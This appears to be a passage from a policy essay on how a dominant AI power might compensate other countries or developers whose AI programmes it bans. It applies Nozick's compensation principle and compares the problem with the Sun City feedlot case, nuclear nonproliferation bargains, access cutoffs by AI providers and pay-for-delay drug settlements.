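Most independent developers would really want the AI, but all the dominant power would gain by stopping them is a lower risk that they will violate its people's rights. Nozick first writes that someone in this position need receive only full compensation, which is 15 in the example. Two pages later he requires only compensation for disadvantage, which is zero here. He concedes that the idea of an unproductive exchange doesn't explain this second reduction. He leaves open whether his principle follows from deeper ones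 and admits that he is "not completely comfortable" using it before he has worked out the details.

Nozick has an argument against paying the developer 30 instead of 15, but little beyond his examples to justify paying nothing instead of 15. His example of the manufacturer who loses his most profitable process is convincing when the process might kill the neighbours, but less so when the danger is barely large enough to justify forbidding it. Mack's view that the neighbours should pay some or all of the cost of removing a dangerous tree suggests a better rule, under which the payment would approach 15 as the danger became smaller.

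Besides requiring the developer to stop, the dominant power might demand his model weights or his engineers' discoveries. It would then gain something it couldn't have had if he didn't exist. That would be a productive exchange, so by Nozick's reasoning he could refuse to sell or hold out for a better price.

Rabinowitz would sometimes limit that right. In his example, John needs Sam's rope to save his daughter, and Sam won't let him use it. Rabinowitz thinks John may take the rope if he fully compensates Sam, because a rule that lets people do this to prevent serious and irreversible injuries makes everyone safer and burdens them little. Under his rule, a dominant power could take a safety technique it needed to prevent a catastrophe, and would owe the inventor only what he lost by giving it up. That exception is reasonable in a real emergency, but it wouldn't cover taking a rival's commercial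 secrets.

### Where the developer was heading

Nozick says he "shamelessly" ignores several difficulties with full compensation. One is whether compensation for someone whose position was improving should restore the position he had or give him the one he was heading toward.

For AI, how the developer's gain and the value of his access change over time could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose his net gain would have doubled each year, from 60 to 120 to 240, while the value of his access rose from 45 to 60 to 75. Full compensation would be the difference, which is 15 in the first year, 60 in the second and 165 in the third. If the value of access also doubled each year, the three payments would be 15, 30 and 60. A developer should therefore care less about the first year's payment than about whether his access will keep up with the best models.

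The amount owed also depends on when the loss is measured. Nozick notes that measuring a loss only when compensation is paid encourages wrongs, because harm fades with time. A country that hadn't trained a large model for twenty years might have nobody left who knew what it was missing, and might settle for very little. It would do better to agree at the start on how to calculate the payment and have someone outside the dominant power update the figures.

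Applying the lower standard requires choosing whom to compare the developer with. The developer with 45 has no complaint if he is compared with people who never develop AI and have 40, but he is 25 short of the dominant power's citizens if they have 70. Nozick judges the epileptic's disadvantage by life in a society that depends on cars. Similarly, a developer should probably be compared with the people he has to work and compete with, who in many industries would include the dominant power's citizens.

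### The feedlot at Sun City

In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court of Arizona ordered a business to close and made the company that wanted it closed compensate the owner.

Webb had begun planning Sun City, a retirement town west of Phoenix, in 1959. The company bought 20,000 acres of farmland at $750 an acre, when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000. Cattle feedlots had stood nearby since 1956. Spur bought its feedlot in 1960 and by 1962 had expanded it from 35 acres to 114, while Sun City grew towards it. In 1967 Webb sued, complaining that more than 1,300 lots were unfit to develop and sell as homes. In its opinion, quoted in a case brief from Occidental College, the court accepted that Spur managed its feedlot well. But 30,000 cattle produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day, and the wind carried the flies and the smell into Sun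 City.

Courts had traditionally either made the owner of a nuisance pay damages or ordered him to stop. Collins's *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs Incurred* explains that this court ordered Spur to stop and then made Webb pay a reasonable amount of the cost. The judges held that Spur had done nothing wrong but had to leave for the sake of the residents. They would have felt justified in refusing to help Webb if it had been the only one to suffer, because it had moved next to the feedlot. According to ELR's *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), Webb had to pay because it had knowingly brought people into a farming area.

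The court was less clear about the amount. It first said that Webb must pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving or shutting down. In the next paragraph it sent the case back for a hearing on the damages Spur had suffered as a reasonable and direct result of the ban. Collins notes that this could mean all of those losses or only a reasonable part of them. The first reading comes close to Nozick's full compensation and the second falls below it. Spur would not receive a share of what Webb gained from selling the lots under either reading.

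Full compensation may have been manageable. According to a 1971 press cutting, preserved with News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973), Spur's lawyer put the company's possible loss at nearly $2 million. Spread over 1,300 lots, that would be about $1,500 a lot.

Under Nozick's principle, the people whose safety improves pay the compensation, which in Sun City would mean the residents. The Arizona court instead charged Webb, the company that had created the conflict. The court took the same view in 1973, when about 145 residents were suing Spur for damages, and ruled that Webb would have to pay part of any award because it had encouraged them to move there. The News-Sun objected that the residents should decide whom to sue.

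For AI, Nozick's rule would spread the cost of compensation over every country that became safer, including poor ones with no laboratories. The court's reasoning would make any leading company pay more if it had knowingly helped to create the danger, for example by starting a race that others felt they had to join. That seems fairer, though someone would have to judge who started the race.

The court also considered who had arrived first. It said that if Spur had set up on the outskirts of a city that then grew towards it, Spur would have had to bear the cost itself. Collins explains that most American courts don't let a nuisance continue merely because it came first, since the first owner could then burden the surrounding land for ever. So Spur's early arrival helped it get compensation but didn't entitle it to stay. An AI laboratory that opened before anyone proposed a ban would have a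 similar claim. A laboratory that opened afterwards would have a weaker claim, and one that tripled in size once a ban seemed likely would have a weaker claim for what it had added.

The comparison fails because Spur could feed cattle somewhere else, which made the cost of moving a sensible measure of compensation. A laboratory whose accident could endanger the whole world has nowhere to move, so its owner loses the business itself. According to the Occidental College brief, the right time to negotiate was early in the development of Sun City. The same is true of AI, since full compensation in the example triples from 15 to 45 once the developer has spent 30.

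### What access leaves out

A developer who builds his own AI gets several things from it, and access replaces some of them much better than others. The example so far leaves out this difference by using a single value for access.

| What the developer's own AI gives him | How far access replaces it | What might make up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a capable model | Mostly, for the functions on sale | Money to spend with another provider |
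| Know-how | Very little | Research on smaller models, jobs in the provider's laboratory |
| Revenue | Only what he can earn as a customer | Money or a share of profits |
| Control over the model's values | Only the settings the provider allows | Votes on the model's rules |
| Secrecy | Not if the provider can read his requests | Computers under his own control |
| Military security | Partly at best | Defensive tools and a binding security guarantee |
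| Bargaining power | No, since the provider can withdraw access | A second supplier, a veto over changes in terms |

Secrecy and control matter most when the customer is a government. A trade ministry could hardly use the dominant power's model to prepare for negotiations with that power if the other side's officials could read its requests. A school system might find that the model gives another country's account of a disputed border. Comparing how well the two models write software would not reveal either problem.

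Under the lower standard, the developer would get nothing for most of these losses. Countries that have never built AI don't control a model's values or earn money from selling one, so a country that loses these things is only returning to the normal situation. To be paid for them, the developer would need full compensation or a negotiated price.

Military security is different, because Nozick's independents lose something very similar. Once the agency forbids them to enforce their rights, they can no longer credibly threaten to punish a client who wrongs them. The agency compensates them by protecting them against its clients. For a country that wanted AI for its own defence, the closest equivalent would be protection against attacks that used the dominant power's AI, which a licence to use a chatbot would do little to provide.

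The access now on sale often lacks the functions such a country would most want. In "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI presents the model as state of the art in cybersecurity, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for some users through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

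Anthropic also distinguishes between versions of one model. Its "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Customers who receive only a safeguarded version therefore don't get all the capabilities the developer has.

The companies have good reason to withhold these functions, since a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous if an attacker can use it. But the hospital's own engineers could use the same skill to find the weaknesses first. A provider could search for weaknesses on another country's behalf and send it the repairs, though the country would then have to show its most sensitive software to the power that had closed its laboratory.

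Restricted access also exposes a weakness in the lower standard. Suppose the dominant power removes some functions, so that access is worth 35 to the developer instead of 45. If other people still have 40, it now owes him 5 for disadvantage, and full compensation rises from 15 to 25. If it removes the same functions for everyone, other people fall to 30 and it owes him nothing for disadvantage, so it can reduce what it owes him by giving everybody a worse product. Full compensation stays at 25 because it depends on what he could have built himself.

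### Money, computers, shares and votes

Money is the most flexible form of compensation, but it is less useful when it can be spent in only one place. Nozick expects his protection agency to almost always get back the money it pays independents, because they will put it toward buying the agency's protection. A dominant power that was the only seller of advanced AI could pay the developer 15 and then raise the price of access by 15. Compensation in money therefore requires either a limit on the price of access or a competing seller.

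Computing capacity in the developer's own country would let him run open-weight models and train small ones. His engineers would stay in practice, and he could keep his secrets within the country. But he could also use the computers to break the ban, so the dominant power would want to inspect them. Frequent inspections would make it harder to keep secrets.

Shares in the dominant company come closest to solving the problem of growth. If the company makes a profit of 500 a year, a 3% share pays 15. If profits rise tenfold in two years, the same share pays 150, close to the 165 the developer would have lost by then in the faster-growing example. But in a bad year for the company he might receive nothing, even though the ban still cost him as much. He would also profit whenever the company sold more AI, including AI he thought unsafe.

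Votes give him some control over what the model will and won't do, which neither money nor computers can provide. But a small share of the votes on every decision may be worth very little. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country with 5% of the votes could never outvote the American majority on an ordinary decision. A veto over a few subjects, such as the price of access or how the model handles that country's laws, would be worth more to it.

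The cheapest payment may be one that makes the ban unnecessary. Nozick was surprised to find that his principle could lead to something like public insurance. If a rule forbids people to do something risky without liability insurance, and this disadvantages those who can't afford it, they can use their compensation to buy the insurance and then go ahead. He also suggests that airports might pay to soundproof nearby houses and then compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value.

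Insurance can't cover a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay, but a dominant power could pay for an independent developer's guards, monitoring and inspections. If these cost 10 and made his laboratory as safe as the dominant power's own, he would keep his full 60, and the dominant power would spend 10 instead of the 15 it would otherwise owe him on top of free access.

The answer then depends on whether the safeguards work. In October 1970, a few weeks after a judge first ordered its feedlot to close, Spur announced that it could stop the smell with pipes along the edge of the pens that released a chemical vapour whenever the wind blew towards Sun City. According to another cutting preserved with the News-Sun editorial, the system cost about $4,000 to install and would cost some $12,000 a year to run, far less than the nearly $2 million that Spur later said it might lose by moving. As evidence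 that the system worked, the company said that its vice-president and a foreman had gone to Sun City several times after heavy rain and smelled nothing. The feedlot still had to close. An independent developer who wanted to keep his laboratory open would need to let someone else test his safeguards.

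## Whether access would last once independence was given up

When a developer closes his laboratory in return for access to someone else's models, he gives up most of his bargaining power at the start and receives his compensation over many years. His engineers take other jobs, his computers go out of date, and the dominant power pulls further ahead. If it later cuts off his access, he will have much less to threaten it with than when he stopped. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides might gain from a lasting exchange but one of them can't bind itself to keep its promise.

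*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. A government's promise can be sincere without being credible, because the government may lose the next election to people who see no reason to keep paying.

### A two-period example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an independent developer's programme would bring him 15 a year, and that his stopping it would be worth 30 a year to the dominant power. If the dominant power paid him 20 a year to stop for two years, he would get 40 instead of 30, and the dominant power would pay 40 for something worth 60 to it, so both would gain.

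At the start of the second year, the dominant power reconsiders the deal. The independent has lost so many engineers that he has only a one in four chance of restarting. If the dominant power stops paying, its expected loss is a quarter of 30, or 7.5, so it has no reason to pay more than that. The independent foresees this and expects 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 from the deal. He turns it down because he would earn 30 by carrying on.

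In general, the dominant power will go on paying an amount s only if

s ≤ rH + L,

where r is the chance that the independent restarts if the payments stop, H the harm that a restart would do to the dominant power, and L whatever else it would lose by breaking its promise, such as the trust of other countries. Both r and H are likely to fall with time, H because the dominant power will improve its defences. In the example, L would have to be at least 12.5 to keep the full 20 coming.

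The dominant power could pay more in the first year. If the independent got 25 then, he would come out ahead even with 7.5 in the second. But he might take the 25 and keep building in secret, so the dominant power would need inspectors in place before it paid.

A ban imposed by force takes away the independent's chance to refuse the deal and leaves the dominant power just as tempted to stop the compensation. If the compensation stops, the ban becomes wrong on Nozick's principle, but the independent may no longer be able to do anything about it.

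In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when a much stronger party would keep trading with a weaker one instead of robbing it. His stronger party is a hypothetical AI that cares nothing for human welfare, but most of his reasoning would apply to a state. In his basic model, the AI gains most from stealing with impunity, less from trading, and least from stealing and being punished. It therefore trades if people would punish a theft, which they will do only if punishing it leaves them better off than tolerating it.

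Thompson then assumes there is no power to punish and looks for other restraints. If people can move to a rival AI, each AI has to limit what it takes. A monopolist that expects to stay in charge for a long time will leave people enough to keep them productive. Even one with no long-term interest in them may pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, if people would otherwise produce only enough to live on. Thompson finds that people do worse in each successive case, though they avoid catastrophe.

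Long-term self-interest might therefore stop a dominant power from ruining a country that had given up AI, without making the dominant power provide everything it had promised. The country would be safer if it kept something else that the dominant power needed every year. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and could refuse to service them. A country with no such export would have to rely on the dominant power's concern for its own reputation.

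### Four nuclear agreements

Governments have exchanged restraint for technology and promises since the 1960s. The largest such exchange, in force since 1970, is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs. Under Article II, all other members promise never to acquire one. Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

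The countries without weapons had to meet their obligations at once and let inspectors check, while Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. More than half a century later, all five nuclear powers still have their weapons, although the United States and Russia have far fewer than at the height of the Cold War. Many members did get civil reactors, but suppliers later tried to narrow the offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that in 2004 President George W. Bush asked suppliers to stop selling the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel to any country that lacked it. They couldn't agree, and the Obama administration instead attached conditions to some of its agreements with individual countries.

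The countries without nuclear weapons could once press for compensation by threatening to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse, because its members had to decide after 25 years whether to renew it. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in return for more thorough reviews and a set of disarmament goals. One goal was a ban on nuclear tests, which countries signed in 1996 but which has still not taken legal effect.

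Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) connects this right, along with the promises of technology and disarmament, to the belief that a small arsenal is enough to deter any enemy. On that view, countries gave up a weapon they could have used, and may seek it if they feel threatened. But the treaty also reflects a fear that nuclear weapons will spread, and by that reasoning any withdrawal endangers everyone else. Few countries have wanted to leave, probably because most benefit when their neighbours also have no bomb. An AI ban would be more likely to last if the countries it bound also felt safer because of it, even if the payments disappointed them.

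North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after a separate bargain had failed. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme: a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction, and a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States would arrange for two modern reactors by a target date of 2003, supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready, and move towards normal relations. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

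The plutonium freeze lasted eight years under inspection, and the oil came, though often late. The new reactors fell far behind schedule, and builders did not pour the first concrete for one until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted its old reactor. It tested a bomb in 2006, and the new reactors were never finished.

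North Korea had kept r high by freezing its plants instead of destroying them, so when the oil stopped it could resume making plutonium within months. This protected it against non-payment but left the other side with little security, and the enrichment work suggests that North Korea didn't intend to rely on the bargain.

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American aid. In the first exchange, which took place over ten months, Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads and Russia sent back fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium.

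In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Americans and British sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not require them to fight. It obliged them to consult and, if an attacker used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

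So Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to hold back, and Russia broke the open-ended promise after they were gone. Ukraine lacked the codes, so it would have needed time and money to turn the warheads into a usable deterrent, and nobody knows whether keeping them would have prevented the invasion. Similarly, a developer who trains his models on rented foreign chips has less to bargain with than one would think from looking at his laboratory.

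The United Arab Emirates has done best. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and gained access to American nuclear technology. American officials have since treated such terms as a "Gold Standard". *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) also uses the phrase. The UAE could ask to renegotiate if the United States gave a neighbour better terms. Four South Korean reactors now produce about a quarter of the UAE's electricity.

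The UAE faced easier conditions than most AI developers would. It had no enrichment plant to close, and it could buy fuel from several countries. Because its reactors are on its own soil, a supplier in a dispute with the UAE could refuse the next delivery of fuel but couldn't switch the reactors off from abroad, whereas an AI company can cut off access to its models remotely.

### Reactors, bombs and copied models

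The dominant power also has reason to hesitate, because compensation may help the recipient build what the ban forbids. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that such cases are part of a pattern and that no civil nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". He found that countries receiving civil nuclear help became more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help consisted only of training scientists or supplying research or power reactors. His statistical analysis used a data set he compiled of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000.

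*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to the article. In his own research, Kroenig puts more weight on sensitive help, such as weapon designs and enrichment plants. It is also hard to separate the effect of the help from the reasons for giving it. Fuhrmann's data show that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies. The recipients often have a dangerous neighbour, which is a good reason to want a bomb with or without foreign help. Some may have asked for reactors because they were already considering a weapon. Most countries that received civil help never built a weapon.

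A customer with access to an AI model can use it to build a capability of his own by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing the same. Musk's admission is better evidence because he had no reason to invent it. But it doesn't show how much xAI gained, or what a customer without xAI's engineers and large supply of computing power could do.

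Distillation could still weaken a ban that limits the computation used in training. A distilled model gets part of its ability from computation the provider has already done, so a developer could stay under the limit and end up with a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow. The provider can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, whereas Canada couldn't take back what Indian scientists had learned. But closing an account doesn't erase a model the customer has already trained.

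Copying would also protect the customer. If he has his own model that is nearly as good, he loses less when the provider cuts him off, so the provider can't threaten him as easily. A dominant power that prevents all copying makes its ban safer but leaves the people it has compensated more dependent on its goodwill.

### Access that customers have lost

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, wherever those companies operated. A subsidiary in Singapore could lose access because of its owner, even if it had followed every rule. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they might use its models to help China's armed forces or to train competing models.

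Nine months later the American government intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. An American official confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026).

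The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access.

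Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* adds that Fable 5 had been out for three days, and that the European Union had gained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation. A Commission spokesman said the episode reinforced Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Europe had done nothing to provoke the cutoff, and no promise from Anthropic could have prevented it, so a country that accepts access from a company also has to worry that the company's government will end that access.

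But Americans lost the models too. If a provider can't cut off foreigners without also cutting off people in its own country, ordering a cutoff does more political damage to that country's government, which raises L in the inequality. A separate service for compensated countries would be easier to switch off.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX turned out differently. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, announced that the company intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. The company said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of owner,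 and OpenAI gave the longest notice it provided for, which was eleven weeks.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new date. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added stronger protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that nobody outside the companies knows what these protections are, and that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. It repeats some guesses, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

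SpaceX was in a strong position because its tool, Cursor, had many users whom OpenAI wanted to reach. Engadget reports that only 5% of Cursor's customers used OpenAI's models, and Anthropic was promising more computing power for its own models on Cursor. A country that had closed its laboratories and relied on one provider would have none of these advantages.

Providers also routinely withdraw models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to remove GPT-5 from its service for developers 16 months after its release, with six months' notice. Customers' adapted versions stop working on the same day. The recommended replacement for the cheaper GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input. An agreement that guaranteed access to a named model could therefore become worthless even if the provider fully complied with it. A better agreement would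 guarantee access to whatever citizens of the provider's country can use, at a price fixed by a formula.

### What safeguards would prevent

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes costly signals, which use costs to reveal a country's intentions or change its incentives, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act difficult or impossible. The distinction is also useful for compensation. Paying several years in advance would be a costly signal, while giving a copy of the model to someone else would be a partial foreclosure guarantee, since it would make access harder to cut off.

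| Safeguard | If the provider switches off the current model | If it withholds later models | If its government orders a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model held by a third party | Works, if the recipient has computers to run it | Works only if the provider deposits each new model | Works, if the holder can resist that government |
| Computers on the recipient's soil | Works only with a copy of the model | No help | Existing machines run on, but replacements may stop |
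| Shared governance | Works, if recipients can veto a cutoff | Works, if the veto covers new models | Little help while one country hosts everything |
| Right to resume development | Deters, if the recipient can still build | Deters, on the same condition | Deters, on the same condition |

A neutral country could hold a copy of the model weights and release them if the provider broke its promise. The recipient would then keep the abilities it had, but a copy from 2026 might be of little use in 2030, so the provider would have to deposit each new model as it appeared. It would have to do this before any dispute began, because an order like the one of June 2026 could make a later transfer illegal. Every copy is another target for thieves, and the holder would have to be able to tell a broken promise from a technical fault. Automatic release would avoid arguments, but nobody could reverse a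 mistaken release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that binding commitments can make mistakes irreversible, and that they also make extortion possible.

With computers on its own soil, the recipient could run that copy without asking anyone, but American rules now apply to such machines too. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, announced a rule in November to stop restricted countries from getting around chip controls by renting computing power elsewhere. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new American permission if their use changes. The rule applies once a centre provides a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100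 chips.

The rule also affects countries that aren't its main target. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as places where buyers now need a licence for advanced chips, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that their purchases involve monthly reports. If a country ignored such a rule, its chips would keep working, but it might not be able to buy more. It would therefore have a few years, while those chips remained useful, to find another supplier or rebuild its own programme.

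Shared governance could prevent a provider from cutting off a member over a commercial dispute if recipients could veto suspensions. Even a veto wouldn't have stopped the June order, which came from a government, not Anthropic's board. Members would be safer if several countries had the weights and enough computers to run them, because no single government could then end the service, but the dominant power would have to give up the control that made it dominant.

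The dominant power loses nothing from a right to resume development if the recipient can't use it. In the two-period example, the independent has only a one in four chance of restarting. If he kept enough engineers and machines to raise that chance to two in three, the dominant power's expected loss from a restart would be 20, and it would again be worth paying him the full 20. He might maintain his staff's skills by having them work on smaller models that the ban allows. But the faster he can restart, the less the ban achieves, as the North Korean case shows.

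The right to restart is also a strange remedy if the laboratory really was dangerous. When the dominant power stops paying, the laboratory is still a danger to people in other countries, who had no part in the broken promise. They would be better off if the independent could collect what he was owed without restarting it. Thompson mentions that an AI might post a bond for good behaviour. A dominant power could do the same by placing money with a third party, who would give it to the independent if the payments stopped. In the example, a bond of 12.5 would be enough, because the dominant power would then lose 7.5 + 12.5 = 20 by defaulting. The bond would have to be held where the dominant power couldn't seize it, and it would have to grow as the independent's chance of restarting fell.

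## How to tell compensation from the purchase of a monopoly

A bond would help the independent get his money, but it would not help the people who might have bought his AI. They may be safer without his laboratory if it is dangerous, but if it is harmless, they lose a supplier, and the dominant power and the independent can divide the resulting profit.

### One payment with two explanations

Suppose the dominant power and the independent would each earn 30 by competing, and their competition would be worth 60 to customers in lower prices and better products. Without competition, the dominant power would earn 100 and customers would lose that 60. If the dominant power pays the independent 30 to stop, it compensates him fully, because he would have earned 30 by continuing.

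| Who gains what | Both compete | Ban, with 30 paid to the independent | Same ban, with another 40 returned to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant power | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Independent | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Customers, if his AI is harmless | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Customers, if his AI would do them 50 of expected harm | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If the independent's AI is harmless, the payment buys a monopoly, which leaves the dominant power 40 richer and the customers 60 poorer. If his AI would do 50 of expected harm, the ban is worthwhile because it prevents that harm at a total cost of 20. But the customers still end up 10 worse off, because the dominant power keeps its gain. The independent is paid 30 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the payment.

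The dominant power pays 30 in compensation and collects 70 more from its customers, so the duty to compensate doesn't discourage a foolish ban here, though Nozick expected it to discourage such bans. Rothbard's complaint that Nozick's agency shuts out competitors who do no wrong is therefore most convincing when the agency can profit from paying them.

In the last column, the dominant power returns 40 to its customers, perhaps as rebates, and earns only what it earned before the ban, so it gains nothing by closing a harmless laboratory. If the laboratory is dangerous, the customers gain 30 overall and nobody else loses.

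### Medicines that arrived late

American drug companies have often paid rivals to stay out of a market. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the maker of a generic, a cheap copy of a brand-name medicine, can challenge the brand's patent before it expires. The brand-name company usually sues. In a pay-for-delay settlement, the brand-name company pays the generic maker it sued to drop the challenge and hold its copy off the market until a later date.

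The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) concerned AndroGel, a brand-name drug made by Solvay. In 2006 Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent would expire. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies a total of $72 million. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to urologists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, said the services were worth little and the payments were really for the delay.

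Writing for the Court's five-justice majority, Justice Breyer gave the example of a patent that brings in $50 million a year in extra profit and has ten years left. If the generic maker wins in court, most of that $500 million goes to consumers through lower prices. If the patent holder instead pays the generic maker to settle, the two companies can keep the price up and divide the money at consumers' expense.

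But the majority did not presume that every such payment was illegal. A payment might cover the legal costs that a settlement saves, or services at a fair price. The FTC would have to prove its case under the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs a deal's harm to competition against its justifications. The majority thought courts could usually do this without deciding whether the patent was valid, since a large unexplained payment would suggest that the patent's owner seriously doubted its validity.

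Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three dissenters, replied that a patent is a lawful monopoly. He argued that a settlement doesn't break competition law if it gives the patent's owner nothing beyond the patent's limits, and that the majority's rule would discourage companies from settling. A dominant power could likewise say that it had every right to close a dangerous laboratory and was generous to pay. That would be a good answer if someone had established the danger. But Solvay's settlement ended the lawsuit that would have tested its patent, and paying an independent could end an inspection of his laboratory in the same way. The independent would be content with the money and the dominant power with the ban, so neither would have a reason to find out whether the laboratory was safe.

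The majority's shortcut works less well for AI. A large payment to a laboratory may mean only that the laboratory was valuable, since full compensation would then be large too. A payment that exceeds the independent's loss is more suspicious. The Court noted signs that brand-name companies sometimes pay a generic maker more than it could earn by winning in court and selling its product. In the example above, any amount over 30 would need another explanation, such as a fair price for the independent's safety research.

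### What the delay cost

The FTC staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) examined 218 final settlements between brand-name and generic drug companies from the 2004 to 2009 financial years. In 66 of them, the generic maker received some form of compensation and agreed to delay selling its product. These agreements kept generics off the market for a sales-weighted average of nearly 17 months longer than agreements without payment.

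The study estimated the annual cost to buyers in stages. Brand-name drugs facing a patent challenge had sales of $90 billion. About 15% of them would settle in a given year, and 24% of those settlements would include payment and delay, which gives $3.2 billion in affected sales. Once generics are established, buyers save about 77% of what they used to spend, so a delay of 1.42 years costs them

$3.2 billion × 0.77 × 1.42 ≈ $3.5 billion.

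Under other reasonable assumptions, the staff's estimate ranged from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion. They also found less than a 1% chance that random variation explained the difference in delay. The payments may not have caused all of it, since companies may pay for delay mainly on drugs that would have faced a longer wait anyway. But companies presumably pay millions because they expect a later date in return.

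The industry's defenders instead compare the date when cheaper versions of a medicine arrive with the date when its patent expires. FDA Law Blog's *New Report on Patent Litigation Settlements Says That They Are Critically Necessary* (2025) presents findings from the IQVIA Institute, part of a health-data company. For 84 medicines with patent settlements and early or timely competition, the cheaper versions arrived on average 64 months before the patent expired. The institute estimates that settlements since the Actavis decision have saved $423 billion.

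These results don't contradict the FTC's, because the institute measures from the end of the patent and the FTC measures from what companies agreed when nobody paid. The AndroGel deal brought competition 65 months before the patent ended, but may still have delayed it by years compared with a deal without payment. A dominant power could likewise choose a baseline that suits it, comparing its customers with people who have no advanced AI and concluding that the ban had left them very well off. The right comparison is with what those customers would have had if the independent had carried on, minus the danger.

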